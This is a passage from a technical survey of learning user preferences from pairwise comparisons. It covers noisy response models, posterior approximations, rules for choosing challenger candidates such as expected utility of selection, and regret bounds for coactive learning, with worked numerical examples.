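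P(win) = (1/M) × [ ∫₀ᶻ 1 dδ + ∫_z^M (1/2 + z/2δ) dδ ]

The first integral is z. The second is (M − z)/2 + (z/2) ln(M/z). Adding them and dividing by M gives

P(win) = 1/2 + (z/2M)(1 + ln(M/z))

For a negative margin, the probability of a win is one minus the value for the same margin with a positive sign. Both cases fit into one formula for margins up to M in size:

P(win) = 1/2 + (z/2M)(1 + ln(M/|z|))

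At z = 0, taking the limit of the second term gives a probability of one half. At z = M, the logarithm is zero and the probability reaches 1, where it stays for larger margins. The posterior is the prior times one such probability for each answer.

Akrour and colleagues see an advantage in this model because M is easy to interpret. It is the difference in utility beyond which the user never errs. Someone setting up the system can choose M by asking how much better one candidate must be before nobody would pick the worse one, which is easier than choosing a temperature.

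The averaged curve is also very steep near zero, because some possible values of δ describe a user who almost never errs. With M = 0.5, a margin of 0.01 gives a win probability of 0.549, compared with 0.525 for a logistic model with temperature 0.1.

Multiplying the averaged factors treats δ as if it took a new value for every answer. Akrour and colleagues considered a single fixed δ for each user, but found that one abnormally large mistake could then stop the system from identifying the preferences of an otherwise consistent user. Under the true weights, a mistake at a margin of 0.4 would require δ to exceed 0.4 for every answer, even the careful ones, so different weights with a smaller δ might fit better. Letting δ vary limits the mistake's effect to one factor. It also allows for a user who changes their mind, or for several people taking turns. Akrour and colleagues accept that this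 may slow learning.

### A worked example

Suppose the system considers only four weight vectors, each with a prior probability of 0.25. The current best has features (0.6, 0.4), and challenger A, which is unrelated to the thank-you notes, has features (0.3, 0.8). Subtracting the current best's features from the challenger's gives (−0.3, 0.4), so the margin under weights (w₁, w₂) is −0.3w₁ + 0.4w₂. The noise settings below make the Gaussian, logistic and ridge curves similar.

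| | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −0.3 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| Win probability, logistic, T = 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.802 | 0.982 |
| Win probability, ridge, M = 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.818 | 0.989 |
| Win probability, Gaussian, s = 0.17 | 0.039 | 0.500 | 0.795 | 0.991 |
| Win probability, constant error of 10% | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Posterior after a win, logistic | 0.020 | 0.214 | 0.344 | 0.421 |
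| Posterior after a loss, logistic | 0.571 | 0.300 | 0.119 | 0.011 |

After a win, the system multiplies the prior probability of each set of weights by the win probability under those weights. For the weights (0, 1), that gives 0.25 × 0.982 = 0.2455. The four products add up to 0.583, which is also the win probability the system would have predicted before asking. Dividing by this total gives (0, 1) a posterior probability of 0.2455/0.583 = 0.421. After a loss, the system uses one minus each win probability instead.

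The weights (0.8, 0.6) make the candidates equally good, so they give either answer a probability of one half. Their posterior probability still changes, because it also depends on how well the other weights predicted the answer. The overall probability of a win was 0.583, which is more than one half, so a win lowers the probability of these weights from 0.25 to 0.214. A loss raises it to 0.300.

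After a win, the ridge model's posterior probabilities differ from the logistic model's by at most 0.004, so the choice of curve hardly matters at margins of this size.

Because utility is a weighted sum, the expected utility of any candidate is the inner product of its features with the average weights. The average weights are (0.6, 0.6) before the question, (0.40, 0.83) after a win and (0.88, 0.29) after a loss. One answer can therefore change which unseen candidates look promising. Whether A was a good challenger to show depends on the average outcome over both possible answers.

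### What one wrong answer does

The response models differ most when the user gets an easy question wrong. With the same noise settings as in the example, the probabilities of a mistake are:

| Response model | Margin 0.1 | Margin 0.4 | Margin 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant error | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Logistic | 27% | 1.8% | 1 in 22,000 |
| Gaussian | 28% | 0.9% | 2 in a billion |
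| Ridge | 24% | 1.1% | 0 |

Suppose a user whose true weights are (0, 1) rejects challenger A by mistake, although A is better than the current best by a margin of 0.4. The posterior probability of the true weights falls from 0.25 to 0.063 under the constant-error model, about 0.011 under the logistic model and about 0.006 under the Gaussian and ridge models. Under a model that doesn't allow for errors, it falls to zero.

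The differences become extreme when the user wrongly answers a question with a margin of 1 under the true weights. If a rival set of weights gives that question a margin of −1, it predicts the wrong answer. The user then correctly answers a series of questions that each have a margin of 0.1 under the true weights and −0.1 under the rival. Under the constant-error model, one correct answer makes the two sets of weights equally probable again. The logistic model needs 10 and the Gaussian model about 21. Under the ridge model, no number of correct answers is enough, because the margin exceeded M and the wrong answer gave the true weights probability zero.

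This comparison favours the constant-error model, but that model fits close calls poorly. At a margin of 0.01, a real user may be little better than chance, while the model still assigns the right answer a probability of 90%. A wrong answer then makes the true weights nine times less likely relative to weights that predict that answer. In the logistic model, the factor is only about 1.1. The last comparisons in a run are usually close, so the constant-error model is most overconfident when mistakes are most frequent.

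Combining the logistic model with a small constant chance of a slip avoids both problems. It limits the damage from any one answer, while close calls still count as weak evidence. With the ridge model, a generous M is the safe choice, though each answer then provides less information.

The models also treat contradictory answers differently. Suppose the user compares A with the same current best twice and gives a different answer each time. Under the logistic model, the four weight vectors end up with probabilities of 0.096, 0.530, 0.337 and 0.037. The weights that make the two candidates equal get the highest probability, followed by those with a small margin, because contradictions are most likely when the user is nearly indifferent. Under the constant-error model, the two answers cancel out for the three weight vectors with a nonzero margin, which all end at 0.173, so that model can't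 distinguish a slight preference from a strong one. A real user may remember the first answer and repeat it, in which case asking twice reveals less than either model implies.

### Computing the posterior

With four weight vectors, the update is simple arithmetic. Real weights can take any value, so the sum in Bayes' rule becomes an integral with as many dimensions as there are features. The ridge formula does not remove this difficulty, because it gives only the height of the posterior at a chosen point, up to a constant, and the system needs averages, such as the mean weights. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) points out that comparisons produce a non-Gaussian posterior even when the noise is Gaussian and its size is known.

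To compare the approximations, suppose the two weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1, and challenger A wins with the same feature difference of (−0.3, 0.4). The answer is informative only along the direction (−0.6, 0.8), which is this difference scaled to length one. The distribution along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, 0.6), does not change. Along the informative direction, the exact posterior under the logistic model with temperature 0.1 has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.66.

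**Sampling.** The simplest method draws many weight vectors from the prior and counts each in proportion to its probability of producing the user's answers. Enough samples can approximate the posterior for any prior and response model. But if every answer roughly halves the plausible region, only about one sample in a thousand still lies in that region after ten answers. Markov chain methods avoid this waste by moving step by step through the plausible region, spending more time where the posterior is high. Shen and colleagues use one called the No-U-Turn Sampler to draw weights and temperature together. Sampling takes more computation than the other methods, and someone has to check that the chain has run long enough. These are minor burdens for a fixed batch of answers, but larger ones when a user is waiting for the next candidate.

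The Laplace approximation finds the most probable weights and centers a Gaussian on them, with a spread that matches how sharply the posterior falls away from that peak. It is fast and gives the system a measure of uncertainty. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) uses it with the Gaussian response model. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) assumes error-free answers in its own method, but describes earlier work that used normal approximations to account for response error in methods that cut down the region of possible weights.

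This approximation loses the posterior's skew. After a win, the posterior falls steeply on the side that predicts a loss and slowly on the other, so its peak is not at its mean. In the example, the fitted Gaussian has a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.57, while the posterior has 0.75 and 0.66. The Gaussian therefore moves too little in response to the answer and is too confident. The gap usually shrinks with more answers, but preference learning has to work with few.

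**Moment matching.** This method replaces the posterior after each answer with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. *On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison* (2021) applies it after every comparison, using the last Gaussian as the prior for the next update. Li and Zhu (2024), in *Balancing Optimality and Diversity*, give exact formulas for an error-free answer. Their model uses a Gaussian process, but the same calculation applies to Gaussian weights. If the margin has mean m and standard deviation σ before a win, the mean of any quantity U changes by

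(Cov(U, margin)/σ) × λ, where λ = φ(m/σ)/Φ(m/σ)

In this formula only, φ is the normal density. The factor λ is large when the win was a surprise and close to zero when it was almost certain. A quantity unrelated to the margin does not change.

In the example, m is 0 and λ is 0.80, so an error-free win moves the mean along the informative direction from 0 to 0.80 and reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.60. Both numbers are exact, but the shape is wrong. The exact posterior is a bell curve cut off at zero, while about 9% of the matched Gaussian lies on the side that the answer ruled out. The next update starts from this Gaussian, so Li and Zhu describe repeated updates as exact the first time and approximate afterwards. The errors carry forward, and the result can depend on the order of the answers, although under Bayes' rule the order makes no difference.

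**The centre of the consistent region.** The cheapest option keeps a single weight vector from the middle of the version space. In 2012, Akrour and colleagues used a support vector machine, a standard method for finding the boundary that separates two groups by the widest margin. It minimises

½‖w‖² + C × (ξ₁ + … + ξₜ)

subject to ⟨w, φ(winner) − φ(loser)⟩ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ for each answer i. Each ξᵢ is zero or more and measures how far the weights fall short of the required margin. A larger C makes shortfalls more costly, so the method tolerates a wrong answer without assigning it a probability. When every ξᵢ is zero, the solution points to the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the version space.

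The average of the version space is its centre of mass, which can be far from the centre of the largest ball that fits inside. In a triangle with a base of 1 and a height of 10, the centre of the largest circle is about 0.5 above the base, while the centre of mass is 3.3 above it. In *Robust Bayes Point Machines*, Herbrich, Graepel and Campbell proposed using the centre of mass because the region may be long or irregular. They estimate it by averaging the path of a simulated billiard ball bouncing inside the region, and their classifiers outperformed support vector machines on real datasets. Zilberstein and colleagues use a third centre, the analytic centre, which maximises the product of the distances to the region's faces. It depends on every face, but it isn't the centre of mass either.

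A single centre also discards the spread of the posterior, so it cannot show how likely the challenger is to win. Akrour and colleagues therefore estimated this roughly by solving the optimisation twice, once assuming that the challenger would win and once assuming that it would lose, and treating the case with the smaller minimum as more probable. In their tests with 10 to 100 features, the largest-ball centre approximated the centre of mass gradually less well as the number of features grew. Their sampling estimate also got worse, because they used 10,000 sampled weight vectors regardless of the number of features.

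## Choosing the challenger

The simplest rule would be to show the model's favourite every time. But the favourite is often a compromise that suits every plausible user moderately well, so the user's verdict on it reveals little. A rule that looked only for informative comparisons would have the opposite fault, because two bad candidates can make an informative comparison. Akrour and colleagues use a criterion from Viappiani and Boutilier that serves both purposes, the *expected utility of selection*:

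EUS(y, y*) = E[ max(⟨w, φ(y)⟩, ⟨w, φ(y*)⟩) ]

Under each set of weights, a user who makes no mistakes would choose whichever of the challenger y and the current best y* has the higher utility. The criterion averages the utility of that choice over the posterior, and E denotes this average.

To see how this differs from picking the favourite, add a third candidate to the example with four equally probable weight vectors. Candidate C, which is unrelated to the thank-you note of that name, has features (0.56, 0.56). Before the user answers any questions, the utilities are:

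| | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current best | 0.600 | 0.720 | 0.680 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| A | 0.300 | 0.720 | 0.820 | 0.800 | 0.660 |
| C | 0.560 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.560 | 0.672 |
| Better of A and current best | 0.600 | 0.720 | 0.820 | 0.800 | 0.735 |
| Better of C and current best | 0.600 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.560 | 0.682 |
| Better of A and C | 0.560 | 0.784 | 0.820 | 0.800 | 0.741 |

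C has the highest expected utility, 0.672 against 0.660 for A. But A is the better challenger because its expected utility of selection against the current best is higher, 0.735 compared with 0.682. C's margin over the current best is between −0.04 and 0.16, while A's is between −0.3 and 0.4. If A turns out to be worse, the user keeps the current best and loses nothing, so a wide range of possible margins is an advantage.

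When the posterior is Gaussian, the criterion has a closed form, as Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, showed for pairs. If the margin has mean m and standard deviation σ, then

EUS(y, y*) = EU(y*) + mΦ(m/σ) + σf(m/σ)

Here EU(y*) is the expected utility of the current best, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and f is its density. For a given m, a larger σ raises the result. The system therefore explores without a separate bonus for novelty.

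Choosing the challenger using a posterior over weights, rather than a single weight vector, matters for features that no earlier candidate had. Akrour and colleagues point out that a single vector fitted to past comparisons gives such a feature a weight of zero, which leaves a robot with no reason to try a new kind of behaviour. A posterior whose average weight for the feature is zero still includes positive weights, under which the new behaviour might be much better than the current best.

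Suppose the system shows A and the user rejects it. Under the logistic response model with temperature 0.1, the expected utility of the current best rises to 0.643, but C's is still higher at 0.654. If the user stopped now, C would be the better recommendation, even though the system never showed it. The value of a question can therefore exceed the value of the two candidates in it.

### The best pair to recommend is also the best question

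Suppose the system can ask one more question before recommending a single candidate, which need not be either of the two in the question. The *expected posterior utility* of a question is the expected utility of that recommendation, averaged over the possible answers. It is never lower than the expected utility of selection under the same response model, because the system can always recommend the candidate the user chose, and another candidate may be better. With logistic errors, the expected posterior utility is 0.727 for comparing A with the current best and 0.692 for comparing C with the current best. Without a question, the system would recommend C, which has an expected utility of 0.672.

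Expected posterior utility is the natural measure of a question's value, but it takes a lot of computation. For every possible pair, the system has to update the posterior for each answer and then search all the candidates again. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that this is unnecessary if the user makes no mistakes, because the pair with the highest expected utility of selection also has the highest expected posterior utility, and the two values are equal. The theorem holds for sets of any size and does not require utility to be a weighted sum.

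The proof replaces any pair used as a question with a new pair, made up of the candidates the system would recommend after each answer. When the system asks the original question, it uses the answer to choose one member of the new pair for the user. If it showed the new pair directly, the user could pick the better member, which is at least as good. The new pair's value as a recommendation is therefore at least as high as the original pair's value as a question. If some pair were a better question than the best pair to recommend, replacing it this way would produce an even better pair to recommend, which is a contradiction.

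Comparing C with the current best illustrates the swap. If the user answers without error, C loses only under the weights (1, 0), where the current best has utility 0.6. If C wins, the other three weight vectors remain, and their average is about (0.47, 0.8). Under those weights A has a utility of 0.78 and C has 0.71, so the system would recommend A. The question is therefore worth 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.78 = 0.735. The swap replaces C with A, and the new pair is also worth 0.735 as a recommendation.

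A and C are equally informative challengers here if the user never makes mistakes. If the user's errors follow a logistic model, A is better because its larger margins make the user's answers more reliable.

The swap also shows that the system never needs to ask about made-up candidates. Viappiani and Boutilier note that the argument still works if the original question includes options the system could not deliver, because the swap replaces them with real ones. For a text generator, at least one best question therefore always consists of texts the user could keep.

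Repeating the swap until the pair stops changing is a fast search method, which Viappiani and Boutilier call query iteration, but it can stop before it finds the best pair. In the example, if the tie under (0.8, 0.6) is split equally between the two candidates, the search moves from C and the current best to A and the current best and stops there. The best pair is A and C, at 0.741.

The savings in time are large. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, report these times for choosing one set of options:

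| Method | 187 products | 506 products |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search for the best question | 1,815 seconds | 2 weeks |
| Exact search for the best set to recommend | 405 seconds | 2 days |
| Adding one option at a time | 1.02 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
| Query iteration | 0.15 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

The theorem covers only the choice of the next question, without planning later ones. A question that is poor on its own may make a very good second question possible. Viappiani and Boutilier accept that planning a series of questions would generally be more effective, but consider it impractical except for trivial problems.

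### What mistakes cost

A user who may choose wrongly gains less from any pair. The expected loss from a mistake is the margin times the probability of choosing the worse candidate. This loss is greatest at intermediate margins, because mistakes matter little when the margin is small and are rare when it is large.

For the logistic model, the expected loss from user error at margin z is z/(1 + e^(z/T)). It peaks at 0.279T, at a margin of about 1.28T, where the user errs 22% of the time. Viappiani and Boutilier use this maximum to show that the best pair to recommend is at most 0.279T worse as a question than the best question. In *qEUBO*, Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) prove a similar guarantee for choosing the pair as if the user made no mistakes. The system can therefore use this simple criterion and still come within 0.279T of the best question.

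The worked example has such a shortfall. If we ignore errors, A and C are the best pair, at 0.741 compared with 0.735 for A and the current best. With logistic errors, A and the current best are the better pair, with an expected posterior utility of 0.727 compared with 0.722 for A and C. Choosing the pair without accounting for errors therefore lowers expected posterior utility by 0.005, well below the limit of 0.028.

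The gap can matter more when users are very unreliable. In one of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples, where product utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the temperature is 1, the best pair to recommend and the best pair to ask about have no product in common. Asking about the best pair to recommend loses 0.015 in expected posterior utility. That is small in absolute terms, but it is most of the 0.020 gained by asking the best question instead of nothing.

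If the user errs with a constant probability, the equivalence is exact again, provided the system may show fewer options than the maximum. This condition is necessary because an extra option gives the user another chance to pick the wrong one.

Akrour and colleagues derived the corresponding limit for their ridge model, in which M is the margin beyond which the user never errs. With the uncertainty about the noise averaged out, the expected cost of a mistake at margin z is

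z × [ 1/2 − (z/2M)(1 + ln(M/z)) ]

This loss is largest, at about M/19.6, when z is about 0.28M and the user errs about 18% of the time. With M = 0.5, as in the example, the limit is 0.025, close to the logistic one. On this basis, their 2014 system ignores possible mistakes in the next answer when it chooses a challenger, but it still allows for mistakes in earlier answers when it computes the posterior.

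### Keeping the current best on one side

The theorem assumes that the system can choose both candidates, but in this loop one of them is always the current best. *Learning with the human in the loop* (Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer, 2015) compares this to the game of hot and cold, in which the searcher hears only whether the latest move brought them closer.

Keeping the current best as one side of each comparison demands less of the user and means the system has to produce only one new output per round. It also makes the search smaller. With 500 candidates, there are 124,750 possible pairs but only 499 possible challengers to a given current best. The winner of the earlier comparisons is always on show, so a user who stops early can keep something good.

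A fixed opponent also gives the system a common point of comparison. If it compared new candidates only with each other, it could learn which was best without learning whether any beat the user's current one. A system that chooses both options may also end up comparing new candidates with the best one so far, without being required to. In a one-dimensional example, Astudillo and colleagues used expected utility of selection to choose both options. After five random comparisons and five chosen this way, the system had found a good solution and was comparing it with alternatives.

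Requiring the pair to include the current best can rule out the best pair. Viappiani and Boutilier describe a choice among four laptops for two equally likely types of user, video editors who care only about speed and travellers who care only about battery life. The two laptops with the highest expected utility, 0.55, are compromises. If the pair has to include one of them, the expected utility of selection is at most 0.8. It rises to 1.0 if the pair is the fastest laptop and the one with the longest battery life, because every user can then choose their ideal machine. All of the pairs are equally informative, since any answer reveals the user's type, so including a compromise only makes the options shown worse.

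In other cases, fixing one side does make the question worse. The swap in the proof may replace either candidate, so the theorem doesn't apply when one is fixed. Another of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples has five products and one unknown weight. If the fixed side is the product with the highest expected utility, the criterion selects the most informative challenger, and the question has a value of 0.672, compared with 0.674 for the best pair with neither side fixed. If the fixed side is a weak product with an expected utility of 0.40, the criterion selects a challenger that adds 0.081 to the expected utility of the final recommendation, although another challenger would add 0.123.

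This suggests that fixing the current best does the most harm early in the run, when it may be little better than the arbitrary starting candidate.

### How large can the loss be?

Viappiani and Boutilier give a guarantee for a greedy system that first takes the model's favourite option and then adds the candidate that most raises the expected utility of selection. With error-free answers, the resulting pair achieves at least 75% of the highest possible value. In 2014, Akrour and colleagues cited this kind of argument to support fixing the current best, on the grounds that it has a high expected utility "by construction". But the current best may not be the model's favourite, so the guarantee does not cover their own rule, and they proved no bound for it.

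The reasoning behind the guarantee does give a bound for one round with error-free answers. Let c be the expected utility of the current best, and let V be the expected utility of selection of the best free pair, p and q. Under any weights, the amount by which the better of p and q beats the current best is at most the sum of the amounts by which each beats it, counting zero for a candidate that doesn't. Averaging over the posterior, the gains from using p and q as challengers add up to at least V − c, so one of them must gain at least half of that. The best challenger therefore achieves at least

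(V + c)/2

In the example, V is 0.741 and c is 0.6, so the guarantee is 0.67, but A achieves 0.735. For the laptops, the guarantee is 0.775 and the actual value is 0.8, so the bound can be nearly tight.

If the fixed candidate is the model's favourite and no utility is negative, V is at most 2c, and the 75% figure follows. That percentage depends on where the utility scale has its zero, so adding 10 to every utility would make any pair look nearly perfect. The bound of half the gap between V and c doesn't depend on the zero. A poor current best weakens this guarantee because a lower c widens the gap.

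A bound on one round does not limit the loss over a whole run, because a less informative question also leaves the system with a worse posterior for the next round. The closest later result is for a different rule, used by the 2024 algorithm POP-BO. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) describes POP-BO as comparing each new candidate with the previous one, whether or not the previous one won. The new candidate is the one with the highest plausible chance of beating its opponent. POP-BO's total regret over T rounds is at most of the order of (Γ(T)T)^(3/4), where Γ(T) measures how much T observations could reveal about the utility. Another algorithm, which chooses both candidates in each comparison, has a bound that grows with Γ(T)√T.

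The larger bound does not prove that fixing one side is worse, because bounds can be loose and the two algorithms also differ in other ways. The result also does not apply to the loop, where the fixed side is the current best and the challenger maximises expected utility of selection. No one seems to have proved a bound yet on the loss over a whole run for that combination.

*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) tests three ways to choose the pair using the same criterion. The criterion selects either both candidates or just one, which is then compared with the last outcome or the best so far.

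### Searching for the challenger

With a list of a few hundred texts, the system can calculate the criterion for every challenger. But a robot controller may have hundreds of adjustable numbers, which allow too many combinations to check, so the system has to search. Akrour and colleagues search as follows in their 2014 paper.

1. Draw one weight vector from the posterior and find the controller whose behaviour has the highest utility under it.
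2. Suppose that this behaviour beat the current best, update the posterior accordingly, and compute the average weights.
3. Find the controller whose behaviour has the highest utility under those average weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the criterion stops improving.
5. Start again from other weight vectors and keep the best result.

Each search in steps 1 and 3 maximises an ordinary weighted sum, so the system can use any optimiser that suits the task, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm. The experiments used ten starting points, and the procedure needed fewer than ten repetitions to reach a local optimum.

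The repetitions cannot lower the criterion. Let y₁ be the behaviour found so far, and split the possible weights into those under which y₁ beats the current best and those under which it does not. The expected utility of selection is the contribution of y₁ over the first group plus that of the current best over the second. Step 3 finds the behaviour y₂ with the highest average utility over the first group, so replacing y₁ with y₂ in that group cannot lower the total. A user choosing between y₂ and the current best would pick the better one under each set of weights, which gives at least this total, so y₂ scores at least as high as y₁.

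This is the swap from the equivalence proof, applied only to the challenger. If the first draw in the example were (0.8, 0.6), the search would start with C. The weights under which C wins favour A, and the criterion would rise from 0.682 to 0.735. Like query iteration, the search can get stuck at a local optimum, so it needs several starting points.

The same controller can behave differently on different runs, so Akrour and colleagues apply the criterion to its average behaviour, which gives a lower bound on the true value. This bound undervalues erratic controllers. Suppose the current best has utility 5 and a new controller's behaviour has utility 0 or 10 with equal probability. The user keeps the better behaviour and so ends up with 5 or 10, which averages 7.5. But the new controller's average behaviour has a utility of only 5, so it appears to offer no improvement.

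Their 2012 system, APRIL, avoids averaging over the posterior by using its two support vector machine solutions, w⁺ if the challenger wins and w⁻ if it loses. It scores each challenger by

⟨w⁺, φ(y)⟩/F(w⁺) + ⟨w⁻, φ(y*)⟩/F(w⁻)

The inverse of the minimised quantity, F, stands in for the probability of each answer. When some set of weights fits all the answers, each term is proportional to the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the corresponding region, multiplied by the utility under unit-length weights pointing to the ball's centre. A radius is a crude substitute for a probability. In ten dimensions, halving a region's radius without changing its shape divides its volume by about a thousand. Unlike probabilities, the two inverses also don't add up to one. Akrour and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation lacks the guarantees of the original criterion.

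### Other ways to choose

**Expected improvement.** This rule picks the candidate with the largest average gain over a reference point, counting losses as zero. If the reference point is the current best and its utility is treated as uncertain, the rule is the same as maximising expected utility of selection, because

EUS(y, y*) = EU(y*) + E[ max(margin, 0) ]

and the first term is the same for every challenger. Astudillo and colleagues point out that a 2014 method for fitting hearing aids used this rule, comparing each new setting with the winner of the previous comparison.

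Other versions measure improvement over a fixed number, the highest estimated utility among the candidates already shown. Such a version can fail when it is used to choose both candidates in a comparison. Once the system has a precise estimate of a good candidate's utility, showing that candidate again offers no improvement over the estimate, so the rule stops selecting it. That makes sense when the system can measure utility directly, but when it relies on comparisons, it no longer tests new candidates against the current best.

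Astudillo and colleagues constructed a case in which the regret of this version never falls below a positive constant, however many questions the user answers. In a simulation that began with many comparisons involving one good candidate, the rule stalled while expected utility of selection kept improving. Keeping the current best on one side of each comparison prevents this particular failure.

**Uncertainty.** Another approach is to ask about the candidate whose utility is most uncertain. *Sequential Preference-Based Optimization* (2018) compares each new candidate with the current best and includes a rule that picks the candidate whose utility has the highest variance. Such a rule can waste questions on candidates that are unfamiliar but almost certainly bad.

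A system could instead choose the comparison whose result is closest to 50–50. If answers are error-free, an even split removes half of the remaining probability. But if answers are noisy, two nearly identical candidates also give a result close to 50–50, and the answer reveals almost nothing. Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), which Lin and colleagues compare with their own criterion, corrects for this. It takes the uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the system knew the weights. The difference is the information the answer is expected to provide about the weights.

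In the worked example with logistic errors, the two rules pick different pairs. A has a 48% chance of beating C and a 58% chance of beating the current best, so the coin-toss rule picks A and C. The other rule picks A and the current best, because comparing them is expected to provide 0.45 bits of information, compared with 0.33 for A and C and 0.08 for C and the current best.

Information about the weights is not always useful for finding a good output. Lin and colleagues warn that if a system considers too wide a region of possible outcomes, it can waste questions on preferences over outcomes it could never deliver. Such knowledge does not increase a question's expected utility of selection. The case for BALD is stronger when the system will reuse the weights for later requests.

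Some rules combine uncertainty with a strong candidate. *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Deep Stimulus Encoding in Visual Prostheses* (2023) tested one such rule, Maximally Uncertain Challenge, on 20 simulated patients. The rule performed about as well as an optimistic rule, with a slightly lower final loss, and both did far better than random pairs. At least in that task, avoiding random pairs may therefore matter more than the choice among sensible rules.

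**Minimax regret.** This criterion suits systems that track a region of possible weights without assigning probabilities to them. A candidate's maximum regret is the most utility the user could lose by accepting it, over all the weights in the region. The *current-solution strategy* takes the candidate with the smallest maximum regret and compares it with the candidate that would cause that regret. This "current solution" is the system's safest recommendation, but it may never have won a comparison. Pădurean and colleagues use a related optimistic rule, but start from the candidate the model ranks highest.

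Viappiani and Boutilier applied the strategy to the same five products, now without a probability distribution over the weight. The safest product has a maximum regret of 0.5. Comparing it with its worst-case rival reduces the regret to at most 0.1, whichever answer the user gives. This is a fairly good question, since the best possible one reduces the regret to 0.07. But the two products are a poor pair to recommend, because a user who had to accept one of them could lose up to 0.45, compared with 0.07 for the best pair.

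The equivalence theorem also holds here, with worst-case regret in place of expected utility. Starting query iteration from the current-solution pair provably gives a result no worse than that pair. However, like other methods that use hard cuts, these methods handle user mistakes poorly.

A system can also choose the challenger by directly maximising expected posterior utility, an approach called the knowledge gradient. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (Wu and Gardner, 2026) derives an exact formula for the knowledge gradient with pairwise comparisons.

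## What has been proved about convergence

Even with a good rule for choosing the next question, a series of questions may not end with a good output. A useful guarantee would give the number of comparisons the user must make before the chosen candidate is within a small amount ε of the best, and how this number grows with the number of features d, the number of candidates K and the user's error rate.

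If the user never makes mistakes, the system can find the best candidate on a short list without learning the user's preferences. Comparing each candidate in turn with the current best finds the best of K candidates in K − 1 comparisons, or 19 for a list of 20. If any candidate might be the best, every method needs at least log₂K comparisons in the worst case, so at least 5 for 20 candidates. Knowing the candidates' features can therefore save at most 14 comparisons on a list of that size. It can save far more on a long list, or when the system reuses the learned weights for later requests.

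A user's mistakes greatly increase the number of questions needed. If the user picks the better of two candidates 55% of the time, the majority of answers is right with 95% probability only after about 270 independent answers. At 52.5%, it takes about four times as many. This is why many bounds on the number of questions contain the factor 1/ε², where ε is how far the user's probability of picking the better candidate is above 50%.

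Most proofs limit the total regret over T rounds, where T is here the number of rounds, not the temperature. If the total grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round falls towards zero. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) explains two ways to count a round's regret when the user sees two candidates. One uses the mean utility of the pair, and the other, called *weak regret*, uses only the better candidate. Weak regret suits a user who can keep whichever candidate they prefer. It is never larger than the regret based on the mean, so an upper bound on that regret also applies to weak regret.

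### When the user returns something better

The shortest proof is for coactive learning, in which the user returns a better version of each candidate, as in *Coactive Critiquing*. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2011), in *Online Learning with Preference Feedback*, give the example of a search engine that shows results in the order A, B, C, D, E. If the user clicks on C and D, the system infers that C, D, A, B, E would have been a better order. The algorithm starts with all weights at zero and repeats three steps, possibly with a new request each time:

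1. Show the candidate yₜ with the highest estimated utility under the current weights wₜ.
2. Get a better candidate ȳₜ from the user.
3. Add the difference in features to the weights: wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + φ(ȳₜ) − φ(yₜ).

Let gₜ be the regret in round t, which is the gap in utility between yₜ and the best available candidate. Let iₜ be the improvement, the utility of ȳₜ minus that of yₜ. The proof assumes that

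iₜ = αgₜ − ξₜ

for some fixed α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, the user's version has to close at least half the gap, and ξₜ ≥ 0 measures any shortfall.

The first part of the proof shows that the weights cannot grow quickly. Squaring the length of the new weights gives

‖wₜ₊₁‖² = ‖wₜ‖² + 2⟨wₜ, φ(ȳₜ) − φ(yₜ)⟩ + ‖φ(ȳₜ) − φ(yₜ)‖²

The middle term is never positive, because yₜ had the highest score under wₜ. If no feature vector is longer than R, the last term is at most 4R². After T rounds, the length of the weight vector is therefore at most 2R√T.

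The second part looks at the inner product of the learned weights with the true weights w*. Each update raises it by exactly the improvement in that round, so after T rounds it equals i₁ + … + i_T. An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, which gives

i₁ + … + i_T ≤ 2R√T ‖w*‖

Substituting αgₜ − ξₜ for each improvement and dividing by αT gives the bound on average regret, to which Teso and colleagues added a term for missing features:

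(g₁ + … + g_T)/T ≤ 2R‖w*‖/(α√T) + (ξ₁ + … + ξ_T)/(αT)

If there are no shortfalls, average regret falls like 1/√T. The bound does not depend on the number of candidates, and it depends on the number of features only through R and ‖w*‖. If R and ‖w*‖ are both 1 and α is 0.5, the bound reaches 0.1 after 1,600 rounds.

A user who only answers yes or no gives the system less information. Suppose the user compares yₜ with a challenger, and the algorithm treats the winner as ȳₜ. If yₜ wins, the weights do not change and the improvement is zero, however large the regret, so the assumption fails for that round. But Shivaswamy and Joachims report that a similar bound holds if the feedback satisfies the assumption on average. The proof above extends to this case because the limit on the length of the weights holds whatever the user answers.

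The challengers therefore have to close some fixed share of the gap on average. If the user makes no mistakes, a challenger drawn at random from K candidates satisfies this with α = 1/K, because it is the best candidate with probability 1/K and the user never accepts a worse one. With 20 candidates, the bound then takes 160,000 rounds to reach 0.1. A better rule for choosing challengers could have a larger α, but that would need its own proof.

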